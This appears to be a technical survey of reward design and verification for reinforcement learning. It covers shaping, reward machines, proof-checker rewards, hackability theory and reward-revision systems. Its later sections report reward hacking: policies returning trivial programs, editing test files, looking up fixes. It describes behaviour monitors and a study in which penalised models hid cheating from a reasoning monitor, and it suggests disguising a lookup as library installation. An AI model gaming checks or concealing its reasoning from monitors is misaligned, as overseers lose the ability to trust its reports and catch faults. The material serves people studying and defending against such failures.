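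Suppose a cautious policy always repairs two of the three tests and then runs out of steps. A bold policy rewrites the function, which repairs all three tests 10% of the time and otherwise changes nothing. Without shaping, the bold policy earns 1 on average and the cautious one earns 0. With shaping, if γ = 1 and the last state keeps its usual potential, the cautious policy earns 2 and the bold one averages 0.1 × 13 = 1.3, which reverses their order. Setting the potential to zero at the end of every rollout restores the original order, with 3 for the cautious policy and 4 for the bold one.

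The drawback of the correction is that partial progress no longer affects the total. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) notes that if only the goal earns reward, all attempts that miss it then have the same return. Correct shaping with γ = 1 therefore has no effect in GRPO. It adds 3 to every rollout in the group, and subtracting the group mean removes it.

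Shaping can help algorithms that estimate the value of individual steps. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that such a learner makes the same updates whether the potential is used for shaping or added to its initial estimates. Shaping therefore helps when the potential is a good initial estimate and slows learning when it is a bad one.

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that any other kind of added reward can change the best policy in some environment. A designer who knows nothing about the environment therefore has no safe alternative. The original theorem assumes that the potential stays fixed, but many current methods revise their guidance during training, as Bahrpeyma (2026) describes in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*. Extensions to changing potentials exist, but they need care. According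 to *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025), Behboudian and colleagues found that one way of converting extra reward to potential form could still change the best policy, and they proposed fading the extra reward to zero by the end of training instead.

### Bounds, reward machines and temporal logic

Some guarantees come from restricting the values a reward can take. If a verifier returns only 0 or 1 and is wrong about at most 2% of a policy's outputs, the policy's true success rate is within 2 percentage points of its average reward, because each mistake shifts the total by at most 1. If rewards were unbounded, a single mistake could shift the average by any amount. The 2-point bound may stop holding during training, because changing the policy can change the verifier's error rate.

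A reward machine restricts the reward's structure to that of a finite automaton, a diagram with a limited number of stages and arrows between them. Each arrow has a triggering event and a reward. For a bug fix, the stages might be "start", "bug reproduced" and "fixed", with a reward of 0.1 for the first arrow and 1 for the second. A labelling function, usually a short program, detects when an event has occurred in the environment.

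Because the diagram is finite, a program can check properties that hold for every possible rollout. If no path returns to an earlier stage, the agent can collect each reward only once, and the total can't exceed that of the highest-reward path, here 1.1, however long the rollout lasts. If there are loops, the program can check that none gives a positive total reward. But checking the diagram doesn't establish that the labels are right. If the labelling function outputs "bug reproduced" whenever any test fails, the agent can get 0.1 by writing a test that always fails.

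Temporal logic is a formal language for requirements about order and time, with operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until". A developer could require that the agent not deploy its code until every test passes. An agent that never deploys anything satisfies this requirement, so the developer also has to require that it eventually deploys. Software can translate many such formulas into automata that follow a rollout and detect the first violation. It can also show before training that two requirements contradict each other. *Foundation-Model-Assisted Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning* describes both formalisms as useful because they make explicit the events and stages behind a reward, which a single score would hide.

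### ARM-FM: a foundation model writes the automaton

Experts have usually had to write reward machines. In *ARM-FM* (Creus Castanyer, Mohamed and colleagues, 2025), a foundation model takes a description and an image of a task and writes the stages, the arrows between them, the labelling functions in Python, and a sentence describing each stage. A second model, or a person in its place, criticises the result over several rounds. During training, the policy receives a numerical encoding of the current stage's description, so it can apply what it learned about "pick up a blue key" in one task to another.

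Agents using automata written by GPT-4o solved three long key-and-door puzzles on which every comparison method failed. In a Minecraft-like world, an agent learned to gather wood, stone and iron and then mine a diamond, while the same algorithm without the automaton made almost no progress. Each result comes from three random seeds.

People had to correct some of the automata. One lacked a transition for dropping a key after picking it up, and another rewarded too few intermediate steps. In the robot tasks, the stages were sensible but the reward values were poorly chosen. The robot learned to grasp an object, but it learned to move the object to its destination only after someone rescaled the rewards.

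Creus Castanyer and colleagues state a proposition that their automata preserve the best policy of the original task if no loop earns a positive total and the final reward exceeds anything an agent can earn without finishing. In one automaton, for example, picking up a key earns 0.1 and losing it subtracts 0.1, so repeating the two gains nothing. Their proof is only a sketch, and the conditions seem too weak. Suppose one policy always reaches a stage worth 0.5 and then runs out of time, while another reaches the goal, worth 1, in 20% of attempts and otherwise earns nothing. Both conditions hold, yet the policy that never finishes has the higher expected reward, 0.5 against 0.2.

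The argument works if outcomes are certain and later rewards are not discounted. Discounting also breaks the key example, because the loss comes after the gain and so counts for slightly less. A designer who wants the full guarantee can give each stage a potential, set that potential to zero at the end of every attempt, and use the shaping formula.

### Proof checkers as verifiers

A formal specification states what must hold for every input to a program, whereas unit tests specify its behaviour on only a few. A proof checker accepts a program only with a proof that it meets the specification. Lean, a proof assistant, checks every step of a proof written by a person or model. Dafny is a programming language whose verifier breaks the specification into smaller claims, called proof obligations, and passes them to an automatic solver. The programmer often has to add hints, such as a condition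 that holds on every pass through a loop.

A proof checker used as a reward gives no false positives relative to the stated claim, however strange the policy's outputs become. This guarantee is much stronger than any that a test suite or judge model provides. It assumes that the checker is sound, that the policy can't alter the claim, and that the policy can't use commands that make the checker accept something without proof, such as "assume false" in Dafny. The guarantee doesn't cover false negatives, since a correct program fails if its proof is incomplete or the solver stops without an answer.

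The most famous results are in mathematics. In the MIT thesis *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, Tan (2026) recounts that Google DeepMind's AlphaProof reached silver-medal level at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad and that Harmonic's Aristotle reached gold the following year. Seed-Prover 1.5 solved nearly 88% of PutnamBench, a collection of competition and graduate-level problems. Systems such as DeepSeek-Prover were trained by reinforcement learning, with Lean's check of the proof as the reward.

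The main practical difficulty with verified code is that a pass-or-fail verdict gives GRPO nothing to learn from when every attempt fails. In *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) instead reward the weighted share of proof obligations that a program meets. Their code-generation task gives postconditions (statements about the result) a total weight of 1 and safety obligations, such as staying within an array, a total weight of 0.5. If a specification has two of each, a program that meets one postcondition and both safety obligations gets (1 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1) / 1.5, or about 0.67.

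They fix the number of obligations before the attempt starts, so the policy can't raise its share by adding trivial ones. An audit also compares the submitted specification with the original and searches for unproved assumptions. Its penalties are large enough to put the possible submissions in a fixed order:

| Submission | Range of scores |
|---|---|
| Complete proof of the original specification | 2 to 3 |
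| Honest partial proof | 0 to 1 |
| Altered specification | −1 to 0 |
| Assumes what it should prove | −2 or less |

An attempt with no submission gets −1.5. This order holds for every program the policy could write, provided the audit recognises the cheating.

On DafnyBench, a collection of human-written programs, training raised the share of held-out tasks with verified code from 66.1% to 93.5%. With a pass-or-fail reward and otherwise identical settings, the share reached 71.0%. Part of the gain to 93.5% came from a helper model, trained only to write proofs, that rewrites the hints in each submission without changing the code. Without the helper, the share was 88.7%.

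### A valid proof of the wrong claim

Suppose the specification of the date-range function requires only that the output ranges be in order and not overlap. A function that always returns an empty list meets it. Requiring the output to cover every day in the input rules out the empty list, but not a function that returns one enormous range. Whoever writes the specification also has to forbid extra days and decide how to treat adjacent ranges, because proof checking can't determine what the specification should require.

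Tan saw a policy exploit such gaps. He trained a 7-billion-parameter model to write Dafny programs for tasks derived from APPS, a collection of coding problems. The average reward on held-out tasks rose from 0.022 to 0.581. Programs that compiled without verifying earned partial credit, so this average is not a pass rate. Tan then read the model's answers to five of the tasks and found that many were only a line or two long, although the rise in reward had looked like rapid learning.

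One task, about packing cowbells, required only that the result be at least zero. The model returned zero, and Dafny verified the program. Another, about the area of a farm, contained a helper function that computed the required answer, so the model called it. That program is correct, but writing it teaches the model little about programming or proof. The five tasks show that a sound verifier can give full reward to a program that does not solve the problem, but they are too few to show how much of the rise came from such answers.

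Tan next had Claude Opus 4.5 rate the tasks in a larger collection for difficulty, faithfulness to the problem and leaked solutions. Of the 2,334 tasks, 1,149 passed the filter, including 196 of the 677 from APPS. With the same kind of training on the filtered tasks, held-out reward peaked at 0.247 and then fell to 0.097. A 30-billion-parameter model that received the verifier's error messages and had up to four attempts did better, with training raising its share of verified held-out tasks from 5.4% to 31.1%. These successes are more believable, but the choice of which specifications to trust now depends on a model's ratings.

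*SpecRL* (2026) tests specifications more directly. It trains models to write specifications for existing Dafny programs, and measures how many wrong outcomes each specification rejects, where a wrong outcome is one the program could never produce. A specification of the date-range function that accepts an empty list for 1–5 March would lose credit. This test catches weak specifications, but it uses only a sample of wrong outcomes, so the evidence that the claim is right remains semantic even when the proof is complete. The test also treats the existing program as correct, so a specification that describes a bug in it would score well.

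Ma and colleagues' results on SWE-Proof also show a gap between what is proved and what is intended. SWE-Proof pairs real issues in Python projects with small formal models of the behaviour that a fix requires. The trained agent produced verified code for 100% of the held-out tasks. When it also had to patch the project itself, its patches passed the project's withheld tests for 72.5% of issues, up from 59.6% before training. The proofs cover only the formal model, so they do not guarantee that the patch works in the project.

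The same problem is smaller in mathematics, because a theorem has an agreed statement that people can check. Even so, Tan notes that a team of experts took a month to translate into Lean the key statement of the Liquid Tensor Experiment, a project to formalise a recent theorem.

### Why no simplified reward is safe for every policy

According to Skalse and colleagues, a designer mostly cannot prove that optimizing an imperfect proxy will never make a policy worse under the true reward. They call a proxy hackable if it ranks some pair of available policies in the opposite order from the true reward. Their main theorem covers any set of policies that includes all small variations of some policy. A proxy that is unhackable on such a set must rank all the policies in it exactly as the true reward does, unless one of the two rewards ranks them all equally. The theorem assumes finitely many states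 and actions, and rewards that depend only on the current state and action.

A policy's value is a sum of how often it takes each action in each state, weighted by the reward. Two rewards that rank policies differently give different weights, so there is always a small change to the policy that raises one sum and lowers the other.

Suppose the true reward is 1 for fixing a bug, 0.4 for honestly reporting failure, and 0 for breaking the repository. A proxy that gives 1, 0.5 and 0 ranks the three outcomes correctly. One policy always reports failure, and another attempts a risky edit that fixes the bug 45% of the time and otherwise breaks the repository. The risky edit is better under the true reward, by 0.45 to 0.4, but reporting failure is better under the proxy, by 0.5 to 0.45. The proxy is therefore hackable, although the loss in true reward is only 0.05, and a policy that could always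 fix the bug would be best under both rewards.

The theorem still holds if we consider only policies that are close to optimal or close to deterministic, because those sets still contain small variations. But Skalse and colleagues prove that for any finite set of policies that don't all behave identically, there is an unhackable proxy that is neither trivial nor equivalent to the true reward. This result applies, for example, to a developer who only chooses among ten saved checkpoints. It doesn't provide a way to find the proxy without already knowing the true reward.

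The result rules out a proof that an imperfect reward stays safe however the policy changes. It doesn't mean that training will find a harmful policy, and Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition is arguably too strict, because it counts cases where the proxy undervalues excellent behaviour that the policy would never have discovered anyway. They suggest tolerating small losses, or weighting each disagreement by how likely training is to encounter it. Laidlaw and colleagues' later definition instead depends on whether optimisation leaves the policy worse than it started. Skalse and colleagues advise limiting the available policies or the amount of optimisation, and validating a policy trained on a learned reward before deploying it.

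### Small errors and large losses

Fluri and colleagues' *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* argues that a reward model with low training error can still lead to a policy with high regret. Regret is how much less true reward a policy earns than the best possible policy.

For example, suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and one output in a thousand contains a trick that makes its true reward 0, but the reward model gives it 1. If the model is right about every other output, its average error is only 0.001. A policy that learns to use the trick every time gets a perfect score from the reward model and a true reward of 0. If the best policy earns a true reward of 1, the regret is 1, the largest possible.

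Low error does guarantee low regret if the policies stay close enough to the data. Let ε be the average error on the data, and let C be the largest factor by which the trained policy or the best policy makes any output more common than it was there. Neither policy's average score can then be wrong by more than Cε. Since the trained policy has the highest learned score, its regret is at most:

regret ≤ 2Cε

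With an error of 0.001 and C = 10, the regret is at most 0.02. With C = 1,000, the bound is 2, which is useless when rewards can't exceed 1. For language models, C can be enormous. An answer of 200 tokens, each with probability one half, has probability of about 10⁻⁶⁰, and a policy can learn to give that answer every time.

Developers can respond by limiting how far the policy moves. Choosing the best of n outputs makes any output at most n times as common. In the example, the trick appears in at most 1.6% of answers when n is 16, but in up to 63% when n is 1,000. Developers can rely on this guarantee without knowing what the trick is, as long as they know how rare it was.

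The usual drift penalty gives no fixed cap. If β is the weight of the penalty, the best policy multiplies the starting probability of each output by e^(reward/β) and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose one output in a thousand contains the trick at the start, and the reward model gives 1 to outputs with the trick and 0.5 to all others. The trick then appears in 96% of outputs at β = 0.05, 13% at β = 0.1 and 1.2% at β = 0.2. But a β of 0.2 would also hold a brilliant solution to 1.2% if it started out equally rare and received the same reward.

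A more useful theory would let developers measure how far a learned reward is from the true one and use that distance to derive a limit on the loss. *The Theoretical Reward Learning Research Agenda* explains why the obvious measure, the average difference between the two rewards, can mislead in both directions. Multiplying a reward by 1,000 creates a large difference without changing the preferred policy, while rewards of 0.001 and −0.001 are almost equal but can favour opposite behaviour.

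The agenda's author thinks that if the problem received more attention, researchers could develop a mathematical theory of goal specification within one to three years. Such a theory would still need assumptions about how people's labels relate to what they want, and one of the agenda's open questions is how badly a guarantee degrades when those assumptions are slightly wrong. The agenda does not cover inner alignment, the question of whether a trained system pursues the goal its reward specifies.

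## Revising a reward that has failed

A model that writes reward code in one attempt cannot correct its mistakes. After a check or trial run exposes a fault, an engineer or a language model can revise the reward. The quality of the revision depends heavily on what the reviser knows about the failure.

Suppose the date-range reward adds test results to a judge's style score, and the trained policy writes elegant functions that don't work. The reviser might receive any of these kinds of feedback:

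| Feedback | Example | What the reviser still doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Error message | The reward crashes on an empty list | Whether the reward measures the right thing once it runs |
| Final score | The trained policy passes 31% of the hidden tests | Which part of the reward to change |
| Statistics for each component | Style rose from 3 to 9 while the test score stayed at 0.3 | Whether each component measures what its name suggests |
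| A person's comment | "The code is pretty but loses dates" | How to turn the complaint into a formula |
| A found exploit | A rollout edited the test file and passed | How many other exploits exist |

An error message takes almost no compute to produce, while a final score takes a whole training run. Component statistics come from that same run, so they need little extra compute. Comments take people's time, and finding an exploit usually requires a person or a model to read rollouts.

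Examples that the reward misjudges can also guide a revision. In GRACE, Sapora and colleagues test reward code against expert recordings, show the language model the values its code returned for the misjudged examples, and let it write a debugging function that prints intermediate results. If a reward fits the recordings but the controller still learns badly, they give the model whole recordings and ask it to make the reward rise steadily towards the goal. GRACE also uses the trained controller's attempts as negative examples, which could make the reward worse once the controller has learned the task, because some of those attempts will be good.

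### Eureka's loop

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, combined a final score with component statistics. Their system writes rewards for simulated robots in a loop:

1. GPT-4 receives a description of the task and the part of the simulator's code that defines what the robot can observe. It writes 16 reward functions, each of which returns a total and the value of every component.
2. A reinforcement learning algorithm trains one controller on each function that runs.
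3. A fitness function scores the controllers. For a cabinet task, it checks whether the door has opened past a set point.
4. The system keeps the best reward function and summarises its training run, listing each component's value and the fitness score at regular checkpoints.
5. GPT-4 receives the function, the summary and some advice, and writes 16 new versions.

Under the advice, GPT-4 should rewrite the whole reward function if success stays near zero. It should rescale, rewrite or drop any component that hardly changes during training, and shrink any component that is much larger than the others.

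Eureka ran five searches per task, each with five rounds, for a total of up to 400 training runs per task. Its rewards beat the experts' rewards on 83% of 29 tasks. The average normalised improvement was 52%, with each task's score capped to limit the effect of outliers. Eureka was at a disadvantage because the training settings had been tuned for the experts' rewards, but it could guide its search with the same fitness function that was later used to evaluate the results.

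When the summary contained only the fitness score, the average normalised score on nine tasks fell by 28.6%, and the drop was larger on tasks with more complicated robots. Two rounds of 16 candidates also worked better than one round of 32, so the gains didn't come only from trying more rewards.

An example in the paper shows what the loop can and can't repair. GPT-4's first reward for turning an object in a robot hand added the distance between the object and the nearest fingertip, so the hand earned more by keeping its fingers away. The revised reward fixed this and added a penalty for spinning the object too fast. For spin speeds s above 0.5, the penalty is:

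0.2 × e^(−5(s − 0.5))

The penalty is 0.12 at a speed of 0.6 but 0.001 at a speed of 1.5, so it discourages slow spinning and barely affects fast spinning. An engineer could easily miss the mistake in the component statistics, because a small average penalty looks like evidence of a gentle spin, but could find it by reading the code or by scoring a slow spin and a fast one.

### Letting people choose

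Eureka needs a fitness function. In *REvolve*, Hazra, Sygkounas and colleagues (2024) object that anyone who can write a good fitness function could arguably write a good reward just as easily. This is too strong for many tasks. For example, it is easy to check whether a door is open, but that check gives a robot little help in learning to open it. The objection is more convincing for driving, where good behaviour is hard to define.

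REvolve has people compare 30- to 40-second videos of trained controllers and converts their choices into Elo ratings, the rating system used in chess. Elo ratings follow the Bradley-Terry curve on a different scale, where a 400-point lead means 10-to-1 odds of being preferred. People also tick boxes for what they liked and what needs work, and GPT-4 receives this feedback when it revises the reward.

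REvolve also keeps a population of rewards in 13 groups, whereas Eureka revises only the best candidate from each round. To make a new reward, GPT-4 either changes one component of an existing reward or combines components from two. The new reward joins a group if its rating is at least the group's average.

Hazra and colleagues tested the two changes separately and together. New evaluators, who had not taken part in the search, compared the final controllers:

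| Search and feedback | Driving | Humanoid running | Robot hand opening a door |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward written by experts | 1397 | 1407 | 1415 |
| Eureka, automatic feedback | 1411 | 1434 | 1443 |
| Eureka, human feedback | 1499 | 1557 | 1522 |
| REvolve, automatic feedback | 1529 | 1514 | 1524 |
| REvolve, human feedback | 1575 | 1586 | 1594 |

A human driver scored 1586. Both changes helped on every task, by similar amounts. On the usual Elo scale, REvolve's 76-point lead over Eureka with human feedback in driving means that people would prefer REvolve's controller about 61% of the time. Its 29-point lead on the humanoid task means they would prefer it about 54% of the time. The team ran only two random seeds, so small differences could be due to chance.

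Ma and colleagues also tried replacing the statistics with a person's comments when teaching a humanoid to run. The resulting runner was slightly slower than the one from the automatic search, but a large majority of 20 students preferred it. The fitness function measured only speed, so the automatic search did not select for the steadier gait that people wanted.

### What a search costs

If a developer tries twenty rewards for 10,000 training steps each, picks the best, and trains the final policy for 100,000 steps, the total is 20 × 10,000 + 100,000 = 300,000 steps. Reporting only the final run would leave out two thirds of the training. For a fair comparison, a person writing the reward by hand should also get 300,000 steps to try alternatives.

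Revising a reward uses other resources besides training steps. *Foundation-Model-Assisted Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning* recommends accounting separately for calls to the foundation model, the reward search, the final policy's training and human supervision. In REvolve's driving task, one generation of 16 controllers took about 50 hours on 16 GPUs, so seven generations took about 5,600 GPU-hours. Ten evaluators also each judged 20 pairs of videos per generation, for a total of 1,400 comparisons over the seven generations.

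A developer can save compute by dropping weak candidates early. Training all twenty for 2,000 steps each and then the best five for another 8,000 each takes 80,000 steps instead of 200,000. But this may discard a reward that starts slowly and would have been best in the end.

*ORSO* (Zhang, Hong and colleagues, 2024) treats choosing among candidate rewards as a bandit problem, like dividing a fixed number of plays among several slot machines. Each candidate has its own policy. At each turn, the algorithm chooses a candidate, trains its policy for about 1% of a normal run, and measures the policy with a separate task reward. The selection rule that worked best tracks how far each candidate has fallen short. Roughly, it stops training a candidate's policy once that candidate's shortfall exceeds the leader's.

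With a budget of 15 normal training runs, ORSO achieved a 56% higher task reward than a search that trained each candidate to completion. It also matched expert-written rewards with up to eight times fewer GPUs. Even simple selection rules did much better than the full-length search. Trying eight candidates with the largest possible budget gave the best results.

ORSO's mathematical guarantee assumes that one candidate's cumulative score is never behind another's after the same amount of training, and that that candidate's average score keeps rising. This excludes a reward that starts badly and overtakes the rest, and one that looks best and then collapses, as the mixture for database questions did between steps 250 and 300. ORSO returns the best policy found so far, so a collapse would waste compute but would not lose the earlier policy.

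The method also requires a trusted task reward, which Zhang and colleagues acknowledge is hard to provide for goals such as a robot dog walking with a "nice" gait. It's just as hard to provide one for a condolence letter. If a judge model were used as the task reward, the search would select whichever candidate best exploited the judge.

### Overfitting to the selection tasks

When a search selects the reward with the highest score, that score tends to overstate how good the reward is. Suppose 16 rewards are equally good, but chance variation in training shifts each one's score with a standard deviation of 5 points. The highest score will be about 9 points too high on average. With 80 rewards, it will be about 12 points too high.

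Ma and colleagues trained once with each candidate reward, then five more times with the final one before reporting its score, which corrects for a lucky run. But the new runs used the same tasks and fitness function, so they can't show whether the reward works only on those tasks. A reward may also work only with one training algorithm or configuration.

Hazra and colleagues tested REvolve's best driving reward by training new controllers in two unfamiliar simulated environments. In the first, which had a different landscape but similar traffic, REvolve's reward led to a fitness score of 0.86, compared with 0.73 for Eureka's. In the second, where several other cars were manoeuvring, REvolve's controller scored 0.68 and a human driver scored 0.75. The fitness function gave them similar scores even though the human completed all 1,000 steps and the controller lasted 135 on average. Hazra and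 colleagues suspect that the controller failed early because the car's vision system sometimes missed oncoming vehicles, so the reward may not be to blame.

A language model developer can choose among rewards using one set of tasks and confirm the choice on another. If the developer then revises the reward because of the second result, they have used both sets to select the reward, so a fair final test needs new tasks.

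### Old rollouts need new scores

Training systems often store scored rollouts for later use, and those scores become out of date when the reward changes. Suppose the policy edits the test file in all eight rollouts of a group. The old reward gave four of them a 1, and the corrected reward gives the other four a 0. The mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so GRPO gives the first four an advantage of +1 and the rest −1. The update then reinforces four of the hacks because the system scored them before the correction. Rescoring those four gives every rollout a 0, so the group produces no update.

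*Foundation-Model-Assisted Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning* mentions an early robotics system, PEBBLE, that relabels stored experience to get more out of limited human feedback. The RLOps survey by Zhang and colleagues puts reward correction and the reuse or retirement of stored rollouts in different stages of training, so an engineer could easily correct the reward and forget about the stored rollouts.

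A developer can rescore old rollouts only if the system stored every input the new reward needs. A finished patch is enough to rerun unit tests, but not to check whether the agent looked up the solution online. If the commands and network records are missing, the developer has to discard the rollout. Some training algorithms use a second network to predict future rewards, and this network keeps predicting the old reward until it has been trained on the new one. Average rewards computed with different versions of the reward are not comparable, so a developer who wants to compare checkpoints from before and after the change has to score both with the same version.

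Correcting the reward doesn't undo what the policy has already learned. The developer can keep training the current policy, return to a checkpoint from before the hack spread, or restart from the original model. Restarting loses useful progress but removes habits learned from the faulty reward. A variant of the hack that the corrected reward still misses may be rare in the original model but common in the current one.

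### Repairing a learned reward

Repairing a reward model usually involves new labels, because a developer can't correct it by editing a line of code. In repeated labelling, people or a judge model compare outputs from the current policy, the developer retrains the reward model on the enlarged data, and the policy trains on the new reward. The new labels cover outputs that the old ones missed, such as date-range functions with 60 comments.

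*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) studied these rounds in simulation, with a gold reward model in place of human judgment. Overoptimisation decreased each round as the reward models came closer to the gold model, but the gains began to level off after three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained. Restarting each round from the base policy was the most robust approach but gave the policy less room to optimise. Because the gold model supplied the labels, the simulation can't show whether more rounds would fix an error that human labellers consistently make. If labellers always overlook a certain bug, every round will repeat the mistake.

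In adversarial repair, the developer searches for failures rather than waiting for them to appear in the policy's behaviour. A red-teaming model writes prompts designed to provoke harmful answers, and the developer collects the cases that expose a weakness. *ARES* (2026) uses such cases to repair both the reward model and the policy, whereas the earlier automated systems it compares itself with repaired only one. If only the policy is repaired, the reward model may teach the same behaviour again in the next run, and repairing only the reward model does not remove the behaviour from the existing policy.

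*ARES* raised the reward model's score from 78.7 to 94.8 on DoNotAnswer, a part of RewardBench with requests that a model should refuse. That removes about three quarters of its errors there, and its scores for chat and reasoning hardly changed. This is semantic evidence from fixed examples. A reward model could also improve on DoNotAnswer by favouring every refusal, so developers need to test a repaired model on harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a computer process.

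### Qwen's behaviour monitor

When an exploit depends on a specific bug, engineers can often just fix the bug. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) describes two hacks that worked in nearly all of the environments used to train a reasoning model on coding tasks. Engineers patched the bugs by hand, and the rate of hacking fell sharply each time. Developers can also remove faulty tasks. When the Qwen team filtered out tasks that its quality judge had rejected, training gave better results on two of three coding benchmarks and similar results on the third.

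Looking up a finished solution is harder to patch, because an agent can do it in many ways. The behaviour monitor in *The Verification Horizon* is meant for this problem, and it changes during training:

1. The system records each rollout's commands, network connections, repository operations, opened and edited files, and final patch.
2. The monitor compares the record with a list of suspicious patterns, such as searching for the commit that contains the fix. Each pattern specifies the evidence to look for, the information it might leak, and the response.
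3. If a rollout matches a high-risk pattern, a token-level penalty lowers its reward.
4. After each training interval, the team samples rollouts from the current policy, with priority for those that passed the tests or triggered the monitor.
5. A reviewing agent searches the sample for new shortcuts. The team adds recurring ones to the list and resumes training with the updated monitor.

The monitor's effect differed between the three versions of SWE-bench. Flagged passes count as "hacked" and unflagged ones as "clean", and together they make up the ordinary pass rate:

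| Benchmark | Hacked passes, without → with | Clean passes, without → with | All passes, without → with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verified | 41.35% → 0.70% | 36.49% → 64.98% | 77.8% → 65.7% |
| Multilingual | 23.76% → 0.84% | 50.73% → 66.33% | 74.5% → 67.2% |
| Pro | 20.61% → 0.13% | 33.43% → 50.27% | 54.0% → 50.4% |
| Average | 28.57% → 0.56% | 40.22% → 60.53% | 68.8% → 61.1% |

In the run without the monitor, the ordinary pass rate stayed high late in training while the clean rate fell sharply.

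The policy was trained against the same monitor that defines "clean", so the clean rate could also have risen because the policy used shortcuts that aren't on the list. The numbers alone can't rule this out, but they limit how much of the increase it could explain.

Adding the monitor raised the share of unflagged rollouts from about 62% to about 99%, while the pass rate among them fell from 65% to 61%. The gain therefore came from the increase in unflagged rollouts. The lower pass rate doesn't count against the monitor, because the original policy may have used shortcuts mostly on hard tasks, leaving easier ones in its unflagged group.

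The ordinary pass rate fell, which is some evidence that the monitor removed real shortcuts. A policy that had only switched to equally effective hidden shortcuts should have passed about as often as before. Hidden shortcuts would also have to be common to explain the whole gain. If the original policy's clean passes were all honest, a third of the new policy's clean passes would have to be hacks for its honest pass rate to have stayed at 40%.

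A more independent test would use a second monitor that played no part in training, or engineers who read a random sample of clean passes without knowing which policy produced them. The team could also run both policies on a machine with no network access and no later code, which makes the known shortcuts impossible. If the monitored policy has learned to solve more tasks without shortcuts, it should pass more often than the other policy there.

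### When a penalty teaches concealment

In a 2025 OpenAI study, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues used GPT-4o to monitor a stronger reasoning model that had to make a repository's unit tests pass. GPT-4o caught many more hacks when it could read the model's reasoning as well as its actions, because the model often wrote that it intended to cheat. The researchers note that a weaker model can therefore monitor a stronger one. Monitoring actions alone missed many of the hacks, which is a reason to take hidden shortcuts seriously.

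The researchers then lowered the reward whenever the monitor found reasoning about hacking. The policy solved more tasks honestly and cheated less, but the monitor missed almost all of the remaining cheating. In one example, an agent trained without the penalty wrote that it would skip all the tests, then did so. An agent trained with the penalty discussed possible causes of the bug, then replaced a test's check with a line that did nothing.

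A simplified calculation can produce both effects. Suppose 60% of a policy's attempts are honest and succeed half the time, 36% are hacks that it announces in its reasoning, and 4% are hacks that it doesn't announce. The advantages here are just the reward minus the average, without dividing by the standard deviation:

| Attempt | Share | Advantage without the penalty | Advantage if announced hacks earn 0 |
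|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 60% | −0.20 | +0.16 |
| Announced hack | 36% | +0.30 | −0.34 |
| Unannounced hack | 4% | +0.30 | +0.66 |

The penalty makes honest work worthwhile, but unannounced hacks now have the highest advantage. This can happen without the policy planning any deception, because training reinforces whichever hacks the monitor misses.

OpenAI's result doesn't directly apply to the Qwen monitor. In the experiment on penalties, OpenAI's monitor could read only the reasoning, so it couldn't detect the edited test. The Qwen monitor reads actions, which are harder to hide, because an agent can leave a plan out of its reasoning but can't open a web page without making a network connection. An agent can still disguise its actions. For example, it could install the latest release of the library it is repairing, which may contain the fix, and this might look like ordinary setup.

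OpenAI recommends against strong training pressure on a model's reasoning, so that developers can keep using the reasoning to detect problems. A similar precaution makes sense for monitors of actions, where a developer can use one monitor in the reward and keep another only for measurement. If people repeatedly change the training in response to the second monitor's results, that monitor will also gradually lose its independence.

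### Does every fixed reward eventually fail?

The Qwen team concludes that no fixed reward function can stay effective as policies become more capable, and that the verifier and the policy must evolve together. Its monitor experiment fits this view, as does the finding that the policy learned to exploit static judges of web pages by writing longer code. Skalse and colleagues' theorem offers some theoretical support by showing that a simplified reward generally can't be safe for every possible policy.

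But the claim combines two separate causes, longer optimisation against the same reward and a more capable policy. Gao and colleagues found that a larger policy did not exploit a learned reward sooner than a smaller one, and the UK's AI Security Institute found that more capable models did not cheat more often. In Zhang's experiment with leaky Python tests, the share of false positives hardly changed over 400 steps, although the models were small. The Qwen experiment compares training with and without a monitor, so it doesn't isolate the effect of capability.

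Some fixed rewards also remain reliable during training. A sound proof checker doesn't accept more false proofs as the policy improves, provided the policy can't alter the claim or the checker. The Qwen team cites Rice's theorem, which implies that no program can decide for every possible program whether it behaves as required. A proof checker avoids this limit by rejecting any program that comes without a proof, including some correct ones. The theorem also doesn't establish whether training will find the cases that a particular verifier gets wrong.

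A fixed reward can stop being useful even if it scores every output correctly. Once a policy solves every task, all rollouts earn the same reward and GRPO provides no learning signal. The Qwen team counts this saturation as another reason to improve the verifier, but switching to harder tasks and scoring them with the same proof checker would also solve the problem.

The claim is most convincing for coding agents with broad access to tools, and for judges and reward models that score open-ended work. Developers should expect to revise the reward during a long run there. For the longest coding tasks, the Qwen team uses an agent that inspects the whole codebase over several rounds. Training data selected by this agent worked better than randomly selected data. The team also proposes that the agent should evolve along with the policy, but has not yet tested this.

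Frequent revision can introduce new errors, since a pattern that catches one shortcut may also penalise honest work. For example, a pattern that flags reading a repository's history may penalise honest debugging, which often involves reading it. Developers can keep a permanent collection of known exploits and of honest solutions that earlier versions of the reward wrongly rejected, then test each new version on all of them before training resumes. They also need to read some unflagged rollouts, because a reviewing agent may overlook the same shortcuts as the monitor it updates.
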